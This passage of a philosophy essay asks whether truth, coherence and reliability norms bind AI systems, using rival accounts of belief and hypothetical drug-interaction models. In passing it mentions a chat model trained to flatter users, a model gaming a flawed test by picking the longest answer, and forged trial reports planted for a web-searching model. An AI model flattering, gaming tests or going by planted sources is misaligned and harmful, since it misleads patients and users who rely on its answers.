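Hofweber and colleagues concede that fine-tuning may not connect a model to truth as closely as their argument requires, because raters can reward only what they believe to be true. If two drugs interact harmfully but every rater thinks they are safe together, raters would mark down the correct answer, and training would favour internal states that produce the false one.

Biology has a similar puzzle. Goldstein and Levinstein mention toads, whose visual system responds to small, dark, moving objects. Selection kept this response because toads with it caught more flies. One could say that its function is to detect flies, or to detect small, dark, moving things. For a long time the difference hardly mattered to toads, because most of the small, dark, moving things around them were flies. Similarly, if raters are usually right, a system that agrees with them will usually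 be tracking the truth too, so its training history fits either function.

The best reply is that one function can serve another. Selection favoured hearts both for pumping blood and for helping animals survive, since pumping blood keeps animals alive. Similarly, a careful rater looks up the two drugs and approves the answer because it is true, and training reinforces whatever produced the answer because she approved it.

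This reply works only where raters' opinions depend on the facts. If all the raters share the same mistake about the two drugs, training has never rewarded a true answer on that subject, and without past success there is no function. A defender could say that the function belongs to the model's general way of answering questions, which training rewarded for true answers on thousands of other subjects. The false answer about the drugs would then be a failure. But one could just as well say that this general way of answering has the function of agreeing with raters, and that the false answer succeeds at that. I don't think selection history alone settles which description is right, though it would help to know how often raters in actual training approve false answers or reject true ones.

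Hofweber and colleagues recognize that a camera raises the same difficulty, since it connects a model only to how things look. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) argue in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that linking words to images links one kind of representation to another, without explaining how either is connected to the world. Hofweber and colleagues deny that a model trained on comic books can perceive anything, even though it has images too.

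### Accuracy as a means to prediction

A model trained only to predict text may predict it better if it accurately represents what the text is about. In an experiment that Goldstein and Levinstein describe, Li and colleagues trained a language model on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a description of the board. They then trained separate programs to read from the model's internal activity whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or blank. These programs were wrong only 1.7% of the time. When the researchers altered the activity that encoded a square, the model's predicted moves changed accordingly, which is evidence that the model was using this information.

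The heart's thumping is a by-product with no function, because it did nothing to keep hearts in existence. By contrast, accurate information about the board helped the model predict legal moves, which helps explain why training kept the weights that produce it. The information therefore seems to have the function of being accurate, even though its accuracy served the further end of predicting moves.

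Hofweber and colleagues would reply that the accuracy is only instrumental, since training would have kept an inaccurate representation of the board if it had led to better predictions. But evolution would also have kept false beliefs in our ancestors if they had led to more offspring. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) makes the related point that humans track the truth in at least some domains even though the process that produced them maximized genetic fitness. If a state can't have truth as its standard because it is a means to something else, it is hard to see how human beliefs could have that standard either.

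A better defence of the distinction starts from what the predicted data depend on. Which moves are legal in Othello depends on where the pieces are, whereas what people write about drugs depends on what they think the drugs do. A predictor gains from accurate pharmacology when it continues a well-run trial report, but from representing the writer's mistake when it continues a misinformed post. This suggests that truth could be the standard for some of its states and not for others. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) says that it is arguably difficult to find a function in pre-training that connects a model to the world in the right way. But it also reports a suggestion by Coelho Mollo and Millière that a model might infer standards of correctness for particular subjects from its training.

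### A system with no history

In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and, by chance, creating an exact duplicate of a person. "Swampman" has no ancestors or designer, so on many accounts of function his brain has no function. His beliefs would then have no function to fail at, although he would talk and behave just like the original. Many epistemologists treat this as a decisive objection.

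Graham (2014), in *Warrant, Functions, History*, replies that warrant does require history, but not necessarily much, since trial-and-error learning and self-repair can also create functions. He also denies that Swampman's first beliefs are as good as the original's. Swampman's memories of his own life are all false, and even if he seems to see a red ball at the first moment, no light from it has reached his eyes. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, apply to AI a similar reply by the philosopher Nicholas Shea. A newly assembled system would have no settled representations at first, but it could acquire them by learning from feedback.

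Suppose a random number generator happens to produce a file of weights identical to a chat model's. An ordinary copy of the chat model wouldn't raise this problem, because its weights come from the trained original, much as a heart's structure comes from ancestral hearts. If the randomly generated model's weights stay fixed while people use it, it won't learn anything, so Graham's and Shea's replies may never apply to it. But if a company tested it against rival models and kept it because its answers were true, it might acquire a function in Garson's sense.

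Until then, contradicting itself would make the trained model defective but not the lucky one, although both would give the same answers. A defender can point out that a perfect forgery of a banknote is physically identical to a real one but isn't legal tender. Still, anyone who thinks the fault in a contradiction lies in the beliefs themselves won't accept that it depends on where the weights came from.

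Graham now prefers a different account, on which a part has a function if it helps to maintain a system that maintains the part. A heart, for example, has a function because it helps keep alive the body that maintains it. He allows that an android could have parts with functions in this sense. Today's language models don't repair their own hardware or weights, so any functions they have probably come from training or design.

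### The two drugs again

On Hofweber and colleagues' view, the predictor's clashing credences of 0.8 and 0.5 need not be a defect, since each may be a good estimate of how text continues. The predictor might also have an internal state that represents what the drugs do, and that state might have truth as its standard. But we could learn little about that state from these two credences.

If fine-tuning gave the chat model the function of answering truthfully, the same pair of credences is a defect in the model, even if it wants nothing and no patient ever relies on it. If training selected only for agreement with raters, the clash need not be a defect, because the raters may have seen the two questions on different days and been happy with both answers. Hofweber and colleagues use a separate argument about accuracy to extend the demand for coherence to credences.

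The agent's function depends on how the hospital obtained the agent. If engineers trained it on old prescriptions and rewarded flags that later proved correct, there is a good case that its function is to be right about interactions. If they rewarded flags that pharmacists upheld, its function may be only to agree with the pharmacists. If the hospital simply gave written instructions to an existing chat model, no new selection took place, so the agent's function must come from the chat model's earlier training or from the hospital's own purposes.

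Even an agent trained on correct flags may not have learned to be coherent, because selection keeps what works often enough, and slightly incoherent credences can still lead to the right flags. If the agent produced such credences throughout training and still earned its rewards, then by Graham's standard it is working normally when it produces them now.

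## The view that truth norms belong to the nature of belief

Hofweber and colleagues used the example of someone who imagines being a head chef to argue that a state is a belief only if being false would make it defective. Constitutivists go further and say that the norms of belief follow from what belief is, and so apply to anything that has beliefs.

Cowie and Greenberg (2018) oppose this view in *Constitutivism about Epistemic Normativity*, but they explain its appeal. Constitutivists hold that believing something is correct if and only if it is true, and that this follows from the concept of belief. Since evidence indicates what is true, this claim seems to lead easily to reasons for following the evidence. Instrumentalists trace these reasons to goals and Worsnip treats them as basic, but constitutivists could explain them by the concept of belief.

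The claim that a truth norm is part of what belief is goes further than the claim that truth is a good standard for beliefs. Cleanliness is a good standard for scalpels, but it isn't part of what makes something a scalpel, and truth might be related to belief in the same way. Cowie and Greenberg point out that a truth norm of this weaker kind couldn't ground our reasons to follow the evidence.

### Aims, norms and intentions

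The philosopher David Velleman once distinguished believing from imagining by their aims. *Truth as the Constitutive Aim of Belief* (2011), a set of notes for a philosophy course, describes his account. Believing, assuming and imagining are all ways of *accepting* a claim, which means regarding it as true. To believe a claim is to accept it with the aim of accepting it only if it is true. A barrister who assumes for the sake of argument that her client was at the scene has a different aim, and will drop the assumption when it stops being useful.

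This aim need not be an intention. A juror might intend to accept a claim only if it is true, but we form most beliefs automatically, for example by looking out of the window. Velleman therefore allowed the aim to lie in a part of the mind that natural selection, training or both designed to make the person accept only truths.

That seems to include AI systems, since developers train them. But the notes define acceptance as a disposition to behave in ways that would satisfy one's desires, wishes or hopes if the claim were true. For example, a child who imagines that she is an elephant beside a pail of water, and wishes for a drink, will swing her arm like a trunk towards the chair that stands in for the pail. Velleman's account doesn't require intentions, but a system without desires, wishes or hopes would accept nothing in this sense, and so would believe nothing.

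The view also faces counterexamples. Suppose a history teacher asks a student to imagine the Battle of Waterloo as accurately as possible. The student intends to imagine only what is true, but he is still imagining rather than believing. Conversely, evolution or education may have disposed people to overestimate their own popularity, and these overestimates seem to be beliefs. Velleman replied that mechanisms that favour error can influence a belief as long as truth-seeking mechanisms influence it too. By the same reasoning, a chat model whose training inclined it to flatter its users could still have beliefs.

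Velleman later gave up part of this account. In *Doxastic Deliberation*, Shah and Velleman (2005) still say that some truth-tracking mechanism must regulate a belief to some extent. But they deny that the standard of correctness follows from the mechanism, because how a state ought to turn out need not depend on what in fact regulates it. They treat the standard as a separate part of the concept of belief, so that anyone who classes a state as a belief thereby counts it as correct if it is true and incorrect if it isn't.

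Their argument starts from a feature of deliberation that Shah (2003) had described in *How Truth Governs Belief*. Suppose a patient reads that two drugs interact and asks herself whether to believe it. That question immediately gives way to whether the drugs do interact, and once she has answered that, she has nothing left to decide about what to believe. She doesn't need the premise that believing the truth would be good for her, as she might if truth were only a means to her goals. But if she asks whether to *imagine* that the drugs interact, the facts about the drugs don't settle the matter.

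Shah and Velleman call this feature *transparency*, and they argue that a mere tendency of beliefs to follow the evidence can't explain it. If the tendency had to be strong enough to exclude every other influence, wishful thinking could never produce a belief, but it sometimes does. If it could be weaker, the patient should be able to weigh her own comfort when she deliberates about what to believe, and they think she can't. They propose instead that when she asks whether to *believe* something, she uses the concept of belief and so already applies the standard of truth. Wishful thinking can still influence beliefs that she forms without deliberating.

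The philosopher Ralph Wedgwood also reads the slogan that belief aims at truth as a claim about a norm. He holds that a belief is correct if and only if its content is true, and that this norm is part of the nature of belief, not only of our concept of it. He thinks this norm can explain the norms of rational belief.

Wedgwood's version requires neither intentions nor deliberation, so it could apply to an infant, a dog or a machine. Shah's argument relies on people who can ask themselves what to believe, but only as evidence for the norm. Once we have the concept of belief, we apply its standard to everything we class as a belief, including the beliefs of a dog that has never deliberated.

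### Interpreting a believer

Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett connect belief with rationality by asking how one could find out what somebody believes. Suppose a linguist is among people whose language nobody has translated, and one of them utters the same words whenever it starts to rain. She can guess that the words mean "it's raining" only if she assumes that he is usually right about the weather around him, because his words could mean anything if he might be wrong about everything. She must also assume that his beliefs are largely consistent, because she could learn nothing about the beliefs of someone who both affirmed and denied every sentence.

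Davidson concluded that a believer must have mostly true and coherent beliefs. Dennett reached a similar view by thinking about prediction. We can treat a system as rational, work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predict that it will act accordingly. Dennett says the system is a believer if this strategy reliably predicts its behavior over a wide range of cases.

Neither of them demands perfection. The linguist may decide that a speaker is wrong about ghosts or monetary policy, but she can identify these mistakes only against a background of beliefs that make sense. So having beliefs at all requires some rationality, and someone who is irrational about one subject must be fairly rational about others.

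On Dennett's version, the chat model whose weights came from a random number generator believes whatever its trained twin believes, because the same interpretation predicts both equally well. (Davidson gave history a larger role, and denied that his Swampman would have thoughts at first.)

An interpreter would also hesitate before attributing to a chat model a credence of 0.8 that the drugs interact and 0.5 that they don't. Negative questions like "Is it true that the drugs don't interact?" often confuse people, and a plain "yes" can be ambiguous. If the model handles negative questions badly on every subject, the best interpretation may be that it has a credence of 0.8 that the drugs interact and misreads negations. If it handles them well on other subjects, its answers about these drugs are better evidence that its credences are incoherent.

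### Flowerman's argument

If constitutivism is true, a truth norm applies to an AI system if and only if the system has beliefs. We don't also need to show that it has goals, unless having beliefs requires them. The question is then whether we should attribute beliefs to the system. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025), for example, sets out a basic case for attributing mental states to chatbots and criticizes arguments meant to debunk it. But one could also start from the claim that no truth norm could apply to a system and conclude that it has no beliefs.

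The philosopher Camila Hernandez Flowerman distinguishes three kinds of view about belief. On the first, there are no norms of belief in any sense. On *mere constitutivist* views, there may be a norm, but only in a trivial or purely conceptual sense. *Normativist* views treat the norm as more substantial. She argues that if either mere constitutivism or normativism is correct, language models can't have beliefs or intentions, given their structure.

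If she is right, constitutivists can't use the nature of belief to explain why norms bind language models, because the models have no beliefs. But she claims that the structure of these models rules out belief, so her claim has to hold however developers train them. That is hard to reconcile with Velleman's earlier account, on which training can supply the aim of belief. Hofweber and colleagues likewise think fine-tuning can make truth a standard for a model's states. On such views, a model's structure would rule out beliefs only if it prevented training from producing a mechanism that tracks truth, or ruled out something else that belief requires, such as wants.

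An argument like hers is more likely to succeed against views that require more of a believer. Suppose a norm can govern only things that can recognize the norm and let it guide their beliefs. Then training a model to give truthful answers isn't enough, because an algorithm adjusts the weights and the finished model might never represent the norm. But this requirement also seems to exclude infants and dogs, which many people think have beliefs.

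Shah and Velleman's later view makes it harder to appeal to training. On that view, even if training produces a mechanism that keeps a model's states close to the truth, it doesn't follow that the states *ought* to be true. We would first need a reason to class them as beliefs, and it is unclear what that reason could be other than what the states do in the model.

### Four conditions for a belief-like state

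Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein propose some grounds of this kind in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*. They ask when a state inside a language model is enough like a belief to be called one. Researchers look for such states with *probes*, programs like those that read the Othello board from a model's activity. Here they use probes to try to tell whether the model represents a sentence as true.

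Their *accuracy* condition requires the state to be mostly right about questions on which the model should know the answer, such as whether Paris is in France. Accuracy isn't enough by itself. Azaria and Mitchell had built probes that did well on sentences such as "Penguins can fly". When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences such as "Penguins cannot fly", the probes' accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. The probes had apparently detected something other than truth that coincided with it in the original sentences.

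*Coherence* requires the state to roughly follow logic and the laws of probability, and to stay the same when someone rewords a sentence without changing its meaning. Researchers can test this even when they don't know the answers. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a model shouldn't be confident both that it is and that it isn't. Coherence also isn't enough, because a state that tracked what most Westerners believe might be about as coherent as one that tracked the truth.

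*Uniformity* requires the same decoding method to work across subjects, so that a probe developed on sentences about cities also works on sentences about numbers. There is some weak evidence that language models don't meet this requirement. Marks and Tegmark found that the pattern separating true from false seemed to differ even between positive and negative sentences about cities.

*Use* requires the model to rely on the state when it produces answers. Suppose a model advises someone to take an umbrella in the rain. If researchers alter the model's activity so that it represents "umbrellas help keep people dry" as false, and the model then recommends a newspaper instead, that would be evidence that it was using the representation.

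A state can meet each condition to a greater or lesser degree. Herrmann and Levinstein chose these conditions partly because a representation that meets them would be useful to people who study models. That is why they prefer accuracy to reasonableness. They admit that reasonableness might be more appealing philosophically, but it is harder to test and explains less about a model's success.

Meeting the conditions would be good evidence that the model can accurately be described as having beliefs, but it is less clear that this would show that a norm applies. A botanist can identify oaks by their lobed leaves without implying that an oak *ought* to have lobed leaves. Similarly, if a state does badly on coherence, the direct conclusion is that it is less like a belief, and a further argument is needed to show that it is a defective belief.

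A database of drug interactions, with a program that handles "and", "or" and "not", could do well on all four conditions within its own subject. A mistake in it would be bad for a hospital that used it, but few people would say the database had a false belief that it ought to give up. Herrmann and Levinstein could reply that a believer must cover many more subjects, but adding railway timetables and capital cities wouldn't obviously make the database subject to a norm.

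Interpretationists have a better reply, because they deny that there is any further fact about belief that the four conditions could miss. On their view, if attributing beliefs to a system is the best way to make sense of everything it does, then it has beliefs, and the standard of truth applies to them. They can say that the database has no beliefs because we can predict what it does more easily by looking up its entries. Whether the standard gives a system a *reason* to comply is a separate question.

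### Whether belief needs a norm at all

Cowie and Greenberg argue that constitutivists haven't shown that the truth norm is part of belief. They don't think the norm explains transparency, the fact that someone asking what to believe considers only what is true. Even if asking puts her under a norm to believe only what is true, she may not obey it, just as people who judge that they ought to give to charity often don't. To explain transparency, constitutivists would need to claim that anyone who takes a response to be correct will be motivated to give it, and the charity example suggests that this is false.

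Constitutivists have several replies. Pascal Engel accepts that people sometimes consider the norm of truth and fail to follow it. But then deliberation is transparent only as a general rule, and a tendency to respond to evidence can explain this general pattern without any norm. Philip Pettit and Michael Smith think belief differs from action because our beliefs determine how things seem to us, so we can't notice when we believe something against the evidence. Cowie and Greenberg answer with the case of David Hume, who judged that he had no reason for his belief in the external world but couldn't help having it.

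Shah and Velleman suggest a weaker principle, that nobody can apply the truth norm to a state while trying *only* to satisfy some unrelated norm. But this principle still allows someone to give weight to both truth and comfort, which transparency is supposed to rule out. In *The transparent failure of norms*, Sullivan-Bissett and Noordhof (2019) also conclude that the most plausible kind of norm on deliberation can't explain transparency.

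Cowie and Greenberg make a similar objection to an argument from sentences like "It's raining, but I don't believe that it's raining". Such a sentence can be true, but there is something absurd about thinking it. A constitutivist could explain the absurdity by saying that the thinker is committed to "It's correct to believe that it's raining, but I don't believe it". But "I ought to give to charity, but I don't" has the same form, and people can admit this without absurdity.

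These objections don't affect the contrast between falsely believing something and falsely imagining it, because that contrast doesn't depend on motivation. But it shows only that truth is a standard for beliefs, and truth could be a standard for beliefs without being part of their nature, as cleanliness is for scalpels. If a tendency to respond to evidence is enough for belief, a chat model might have beliefs that no norm is part of. Hernandez Flowerman's argument then wouldn't apply, and constitutivists couldn't explain why the model should believe the truth.

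Schnurr (2017) argues in *The Unruly Mind* that no norm, aim or function is part of what belief is. She compares the view she rejects to the sensible view that one can't say what a tennis serve is without mentioning the rules. But people invented tennis, and she finds it more appealing to think of belief as a natural state of the mind, as boiling is a natural state of a liquid.

One of her objections, which she calls "lawless deviance", is that if truth must guide a state to some extent for it to be a belief, then a state that goes badly wrong, such as a conviction that no evidence could change, might not be a belief, and the norm wouldn't apply to it. Oddly, a developer could then exempt a chatbot from the norm by making it ignore evidence altogether, because it would be arational, whereas a chatbot that was only somewhat resistant to evidence would be irrational.

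A constitutivist could borrow Velleman's reply about biased beliefs and require only that truth have *some* influence on a belief. Most dogmatic convictions would then still be beliefs, but a state that truth did not influence at all would not be. That seems acceptable for a chatbot that produces the same sentence whatever anyone types, since it resembles a recording more than a believer. It is harder to accept for a person with a fixed delusion, because we ordinarily say that such a person believes the delusion.

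Schnurr wants a norm on belief that imposes real obligations and that nobody can opt out of, but she argues that the nature of belief can't provide one. If she is right, showing that an AI system has beliefs wouldn't by itself explain why any norm binds it.

### Which of the three systems has beliefs?

The truth norm doesn't obviously rule out the pair of credences, because it applies to outright beliefs and a credence of 0.8 is neither true nor false. If the drugs do interact, a system that believes outright that they do, but has no settled opinion when someone puts the question negatively, has no false belief. A constitutivist needs a further argument connecting truth with degrees of confidence to find fault with 0.8 and 0.5. Interpretationists can criticize the pair more directly, since a believer's credences have to make sense together.

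The predictor is the least likely of the three to have beliefs. It will continue a leaflet with a warning and a forum post with reassurance, so an interpreter will find the opinions of many writers and no settled opinion of the model's own. It may track some facts about drugs because they help it predict text, but the student imagining Waterloo also tracks the truth without thereby believing anything. However, the content of the training text could matter a great deal. In *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning*, Betz and Richardson experiment with models pre-trained on carefully designed artificial text, and argue that suitably trained models hold coherent degrees of belief and can revise them rationally. An interpretationist might count such a model as a believer even without fine-tuning.

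The chat model is a better candidate because it tends to give its own answer instead of continuing whatever text it receives. If its answers about most other drugs are accurate and consistent, an interpreter can attribute beliefs to it and treat the clash about these two as a local fault. On Velleman's earlier account, it would also need a mechanism that training had directed at truth and something like a wish or a desire.

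The agent gives an interpreter more evidence, because it acts. A belief that the drugs interact would explain why it flags the pair, and a belief that they don't would explain why it clears the pair, but neither explains why it does both. If it deals sensibly with ten thousand other pairs, the best interpretation is that it has beliefs about interactions and is irrational about this one. But if it flagged and cleared every pair, it would be broken rather than irrational, because there would be no reason to attribute beliefs about interactions to it.

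## The view that reliability is what matters

People deciding whether to trust a weather app or a pharmacist usually want to know how often that source is right. Reliabilists think beliefs should be judged the same way. According to process reliabilism, the best-known version of this view, a belief is justified if the process that formed it tends to produce true beliefs.

In *What Is Justified Belief?*, Goldman (1979) argued for this view from examples. We call beliefs justified when they come from perception, memory or good reasoning, which mostly produce true beliefs, and unjustified when they come from wishful thinking, guesswork or hasty generalization, which often lead to error. Our judgements also vary with how reliable the process is. Someone who sees a mountain goat from 30 yards away is better justified in believing it is a mountain goat than someone who glimpses it in the distance,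 because we make more mistakes about things we glimpse from far away.

Goldman doesn't say exactly how reliable a process must be, but he doesn't require it to be perfect, so a justified belief can be false. He has a separate rule for processes that start from other beliefs, since even good reasoning can't be expected to reach the truth from false premises. The premises must be justified, and the process must be *conditionally* reliable, which means it mostly gives true conclusions when its premises are true.

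None of this mentions desires or consciousness. Believers don't even need to know why they are justified. Goldman describes someone who formed a belief on compelling evidence that she has long since forgotten. She couldn't defend the belief now, but it is still justified. A chat model is often in a similar position, because it can't trace its answer about two drugs back to the leaflets and trial reports that shaped its weights.

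Goldman's theory applies only to beliefs, so whether it covers an AI system depends on whether the system has any. But engineers can measure how often a system is right without answering that question. Devitt (2021), in *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, recommends reliabilism partly because it lets people test and trust a system even when nobody can explain its individual decisions.

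Critics object that reliability is not enough to justify a belief. The philosopher Laurence BonJour imagined a man named Norman who has perfectly reliable clairvoyance but no evidence that he has it. One day it leads him to believe that the President is in New York. BonJour thinks this belief is unjustified, even though a reliable process produced it. A model that gave the right answer about an obscure drug, with nothing to indicate where the answer came from, would be rather like Norman. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) describes a reply by Jack Lyons, who requires such a belief to come from a system that developed through learning and innate constraints, as eyesight did. Norman's clairvoyance seems not to have developed this way, but a trained model might do better on this test because its abilities come from learning.

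### Reliability and calibration

A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated and still not help anyone predict which days will be wet. Suppose it rains on 30% of days in a town, and she announces a 0.3 chance of rain every morning. Her forecast matches the frequency of rain exactly, but it is the same on wet days as on dry ones.

A second forecaster gives a 0.9 chance of rain on 50 of the next 200 days and a 0.1 chance on the other 150. It rains on 45 of the 50 and on 15 of the 150. He is also perfectly calibrated, and it again rains on 60 of the 200 days, but his listeners can use his forecasts to decide when to take an umbrella.

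A system can also be reliable without being calibrated. If it answers 100 questions, gets 95 right and states a confidence of 0.6 each time, it is very reliable, but its confidence is much too low.

Some reliabilists extend their view to degrees of confidence by saying that a credence is justified if it comes from a well-calibrated process. Goldman objected with the case of a person who happens to be right in 70% of her opinions and has a credence of 0.7 in each. She is calibrated, but she may have no good reason to choose 0.7 for any particular opinion. Jeff Dunn replied that we should also consider how the process would do in situations close to the actual one. If she was right 70% of the time by luck, her success rate wouldn't stay at 70% in those situations.

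This doesn't help with the first forecaster, whose figure would stay accurate as long as the climate didn't change. She goes wrong by ignoring the clouds. Weng Hong Tang makes a similar complaint about calibration, and proposes that a credence should match how probable the claim is given the grounds the credence is based on. That seems right, but it brings evidence into a theory that Goldman had designed to explain justification without assuming any such notion.

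### Which process counts?

Only a general type of process can have a success rate, and the process behind any belief belongs to many types at once. Suppose a chat model correctly answers 95% of questions about pairs of common drugs and 60% of questions about pairs that include a rare drug. If 90% of its questions concern common drugs, it is right 91.5% of the time overall. Its answer about a pair that includes a rare drug then comes from a narrow type of process with a 60% success rate and also from a broader type with a 91.5% success rate.

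A patient asks a model about a rare drug. The process that produces the model's answer can be described as answering questions about drugs, which it gets right 91.5% of the time, or as answering questions about rare drugs, which it gets right 60% of the time. If justification requires 80% reliability, the model's belief is justified under the first description but not under the second.

The broad description makes the belief's status depend on what other people ask. If half the questions were about rare drugs, the overall figure would fall to 77.5%, and the same belief would no longer be justified. But a description can also be too narrow. If it mentions this drug, this wording and this moment, it fits only one answer, so the success rate is either 100% or 0%, and "justified" means no more than "true". Goldman saw the difficulty, and Earl Conee and Richard Feldman later developed it into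 what philosophers call the generality problem.

Goldman tentatively suggested that a process should accept inputs on any subject, in order to exclude processes such as believing whatever the Pope asserts. But this requirement would also prevent us from separating rare drugs from common ones, which the patient needs us to do.

Lyons proposes dividing processes more finely. He takes the relevant process to be the procedure that actually caused the belief, together with whatever affects that procedure in a lawlike way, as lighting affects vision. If a network recalls facts about common drugs but guesses about rare ones from their names, his proposal would justify treating recall and guessing as two processes. Researchers would have to examine the network's workings to find out whether it does this.

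Judging an AI system's reliability also requires deciding where the system ends. Goldman, with some hesitation, counted only events inside the believer's nervous system. Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, assesses an "arrangement", which is a model together with the prompts, records, tools and human reviewers active for a given task. He warns against describing a model with access to medical records and guidelines simply as "a system that answers medical questions reliably", because it may do well on questions that the documents answer and badly on those that require a new measurement of the patient.

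Reynolds would fix the description in advance, based on how the relevant facts can reach the arrangement, and then test whether it predicts success on new tasks. This seems the most practical approach for AI, but its value depends on how accurate its predictions are. The paper proposes experiments to test them but reports no results.

### Reliability among deceivers

Another objection to reliabilism involves a demon who gives people experiences just like ours, all of them misleading. Their perception is unreliable, so reliabilism seems to imply that their beliefs are unjustified. Yet they respond to their experiences just as we do, and many philosophers think they are as justified as we are.

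A chat model that searches the web could be deceived in a similar way. Suppose someone plants forged trial reports as evidence that two drugs are safe together, and the model reads them carefully and draws the conclusion they support. Its reasoning is still conditionally reliable, since it would have reached the truth from honest reports. Lyons thinks this kind of reliability has some value in its own right, even in the demon's victims. But a patient needs to know whether the model gives true answers when it searches the web as it is.

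Goldman also considered the opposite case, in which a benevolent demon makes wishful thinking come true. One of his suggestions was to judge a process by how well it would do in an environment that nobody has manipulated for or against the believer. This standard would correctly discount a high score on a badly made test, such as one where the longest answer is always right and the model has learned to pick it.

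Measuring reliability by success in honest surroundings is less helpful where manipulation is normal. Devitt expects adversaries to try to make autonomous weapons believe falsehoods, so a weapon's record in honest surroundings would be poor evidence of how it will perform in battle. One could use success in honest surroundings to assess how well a system handles its inputs, and success in its actual surroundings to decide whether to rely on it, but then there would be two standards of reliability.

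### What reliability adds to a true belief

Suppose two models correctly tell a patient that her drugs interact. One is right 95% of the time and the other is guessing. She avoids the combination either way. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski compared such cases to espresso, arguing that a good cup is no better for having come from a reliable machine. If reliability matters only because it leads to truth, it is hard to see what it adds to a belief that is already true.

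One reply is that reliability matters for future questions. The patient should take her next question to the first model, and a hospital that can't check every answer has to choose a system by its success rate. This explains why people should want reliable processes, but not what is wrong with the second model's belief about these drugs, which is true and did the patient no harm.

### From a measure to a demand

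The philosopher David Armstrong compared beliefs to thermometer readings. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that a belief not based on inference is knowledge if the laws of nature guarantee that a belief with its properties is true, much as they guarantee that a good thermometer's reading is correct. But a thermometer has no obligation to be accurate, even when a nurse relies on it, so a reliabilist needs to explain how a standard for evaluating something can also place an obligation on it.

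Goldman doesn't claim to have done this. He calls "justified" a term of appraisal and says he is explaining our ordinary standards, not prescribing new ones. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Justification* reports that many philosophers also expect justification to tell us what we should believe, but that this role is controversial. Someone could agree that a 95% success rate is better than 60% and still deny that any model *ought* to do better.

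Reliabilists could appeal to the value of true belief to explain why these norms bind. If true beliefs are valuable because they help believers get what they want, their view becomes a form of instrumentalism, and the norms don't bind a system that wants nothing. If true beliefs are valuable in themselves, we might have to approve of believing one falsehood in exchange for many truths, as in Worsnip's bargain with the angel.

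Gélineau defends the link between justification and truth against objections of this kind. He denies that true beliefs are goods to be promoted, and treats "epistemic value" as a placeholder that doesn't refer to any substantive kind of value. This avoids the bad bargain, but a placeholder can't give a system a reason to be accurate. Gélineau himself thinks that the real value of truth explains only some epistemic norms, and that others come from the good functioning of the mechanisms that form and revise beliefs.

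That suggests a second answer, that some systems have the *function* of being reliable. But this answer relies on the view about training and design, and a thermometer has such a function too.

A third answer bases the norms on people's reliance on AI systems. *Computational reliabilism* applies Goldman's idea to beliefs that people form by using computers. *Beyond transparency* (2025) holds that a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if the algorithm is reliable. A reliable algorithm, in this sense, has a propensity to give true outputs, not just a good record so far. According to *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026), a reliable process gives its user reasons to act on its outputs, though further information can defeat those reasons.

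This view explains much of what people ought to do. The hospital should find out how often the model is right about rare drugs before relying on it, and the developer shouldn't advertise the accuracy figure for common ones. But these reasons apply to the hospital and the developer, and they come from people's goals or from what people owe one another. A pharmacist owes her patients accuracy because she has taken on the job and understands that they depend on her. A thermometer has no such duty, even if it is more reliable than she is.

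### Reliable without reflection

Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, argues that language models increasingly meet reliabilist standards but lack reflective justification, which requires access to the reasons that support a belief. Someone who accepts that transfinite numbers exist only because mathematicians say so lacks this access, which she could gain by following the proof. Hila thinks language models have something like what the philosopher Ernest Sosa calls animal knowledge, which comes from reliable processes without any understanding of why they work.

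The claim about reliability needs qualifying, because a model can be reliable about common drugs but not about rare ones. Hila also allows that models' tendency to make things up may be built into how they work, which would limit their reliability.

Hila also holds that models pass on what people have already reasoned out, and so are only as good as their training data. This is doubtful for models trained against an automatic checker. Reynolds points out that when developers reward a model for passing software tests or satisfying a proof checker, the corrections come from a standard that doesn't depend on a rater's approval. A model trained this way could become more reliable than its training text on subjects the checker covers, though this wouldn't show that it had access to its reasons.

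Hila places the duties on people, who should apply reflective standards in their own fields and keep evaluating the sources they rely on elsewhere. If only a reflective being can have such duties, then people should look for reliability in a model, but the model has no duty to be reliable.

### Reliability and the two drugs

The predictor's reliability depends on the task. Reynolds expects a system trained only on text to do well where the text is plentiful and stable, and badly on recent or obscure facts, so the predictor would probably be better on common drugs than on rare ones. But unless the predictor's states are beliefs, its success rate matters in the same way as the thermometer's, to anyone who wants to use it.

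The chat model can be perfectly calibrated and still have credence 0.8 that the drugs interact and 0.5 that they don't. Suppose it considers 200 pairs of drugs. It has credence 0.8 that the drugs interact for 100 pairs, of which 80 do, and credence 0.2 for the other 100, of which 20 do. When asked whether a pair does *not* interact, it always has credence 0.5, which is also calibrated because 100 of the 200 pairs don't interact. But its two credences about each pair add up to either 1.3 or 0.7 instead of 1.

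Reliability is stricter about contradictory verdicts. When the agent both flags and clears a pair of drugs, it in effect says that they interact and that they don't. Exactly one of these is true, so the agent's success rate on such pairs is 50%, whether or not the drugs interact. But if this happens with only ten pairs in ten thousand, it will hardly affect the overall rate, and a reliabilist who counts all ten thousand together may not object.

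A high success rate also doesn't show that the agent can correct itself. Reynolds imagines a thermometer with a separate monitor that correctly alerts staff whenever the readings drift, but the staff ignore every alert. The hospital could likewise have software that detects each pair the agent both flags and clears, but if nobody acts on the warnings, the agent will go on contradicting itself.

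## The view that evidence binds every believer

Intrinsicalists hold that evidence for a claim by itself gives anyone who has it a reason to believe the claim, regardless of what they want. Sharadin, who rejects the view, says that intrinsicalists take this to be a basic truth that doesn't depend on any other kind of reason. Some philosophers call the view realism about epistemic reasons. Worsnip's account, on which a claim can merit belief as a tiger merits fear, is one version.

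Sharadin illustrates the idea with two practical reasons. If the Mets are in the playoffs, that is a reason to buy tickets, but only for people who would like to see them play. If Mary is in pain, that seems to be a reason for anyone to help her. Intrinsicalists think that evidence of Mary's pain is likewise a reason for anyone to believe that she is in pain.

### Criticism that ignores goals

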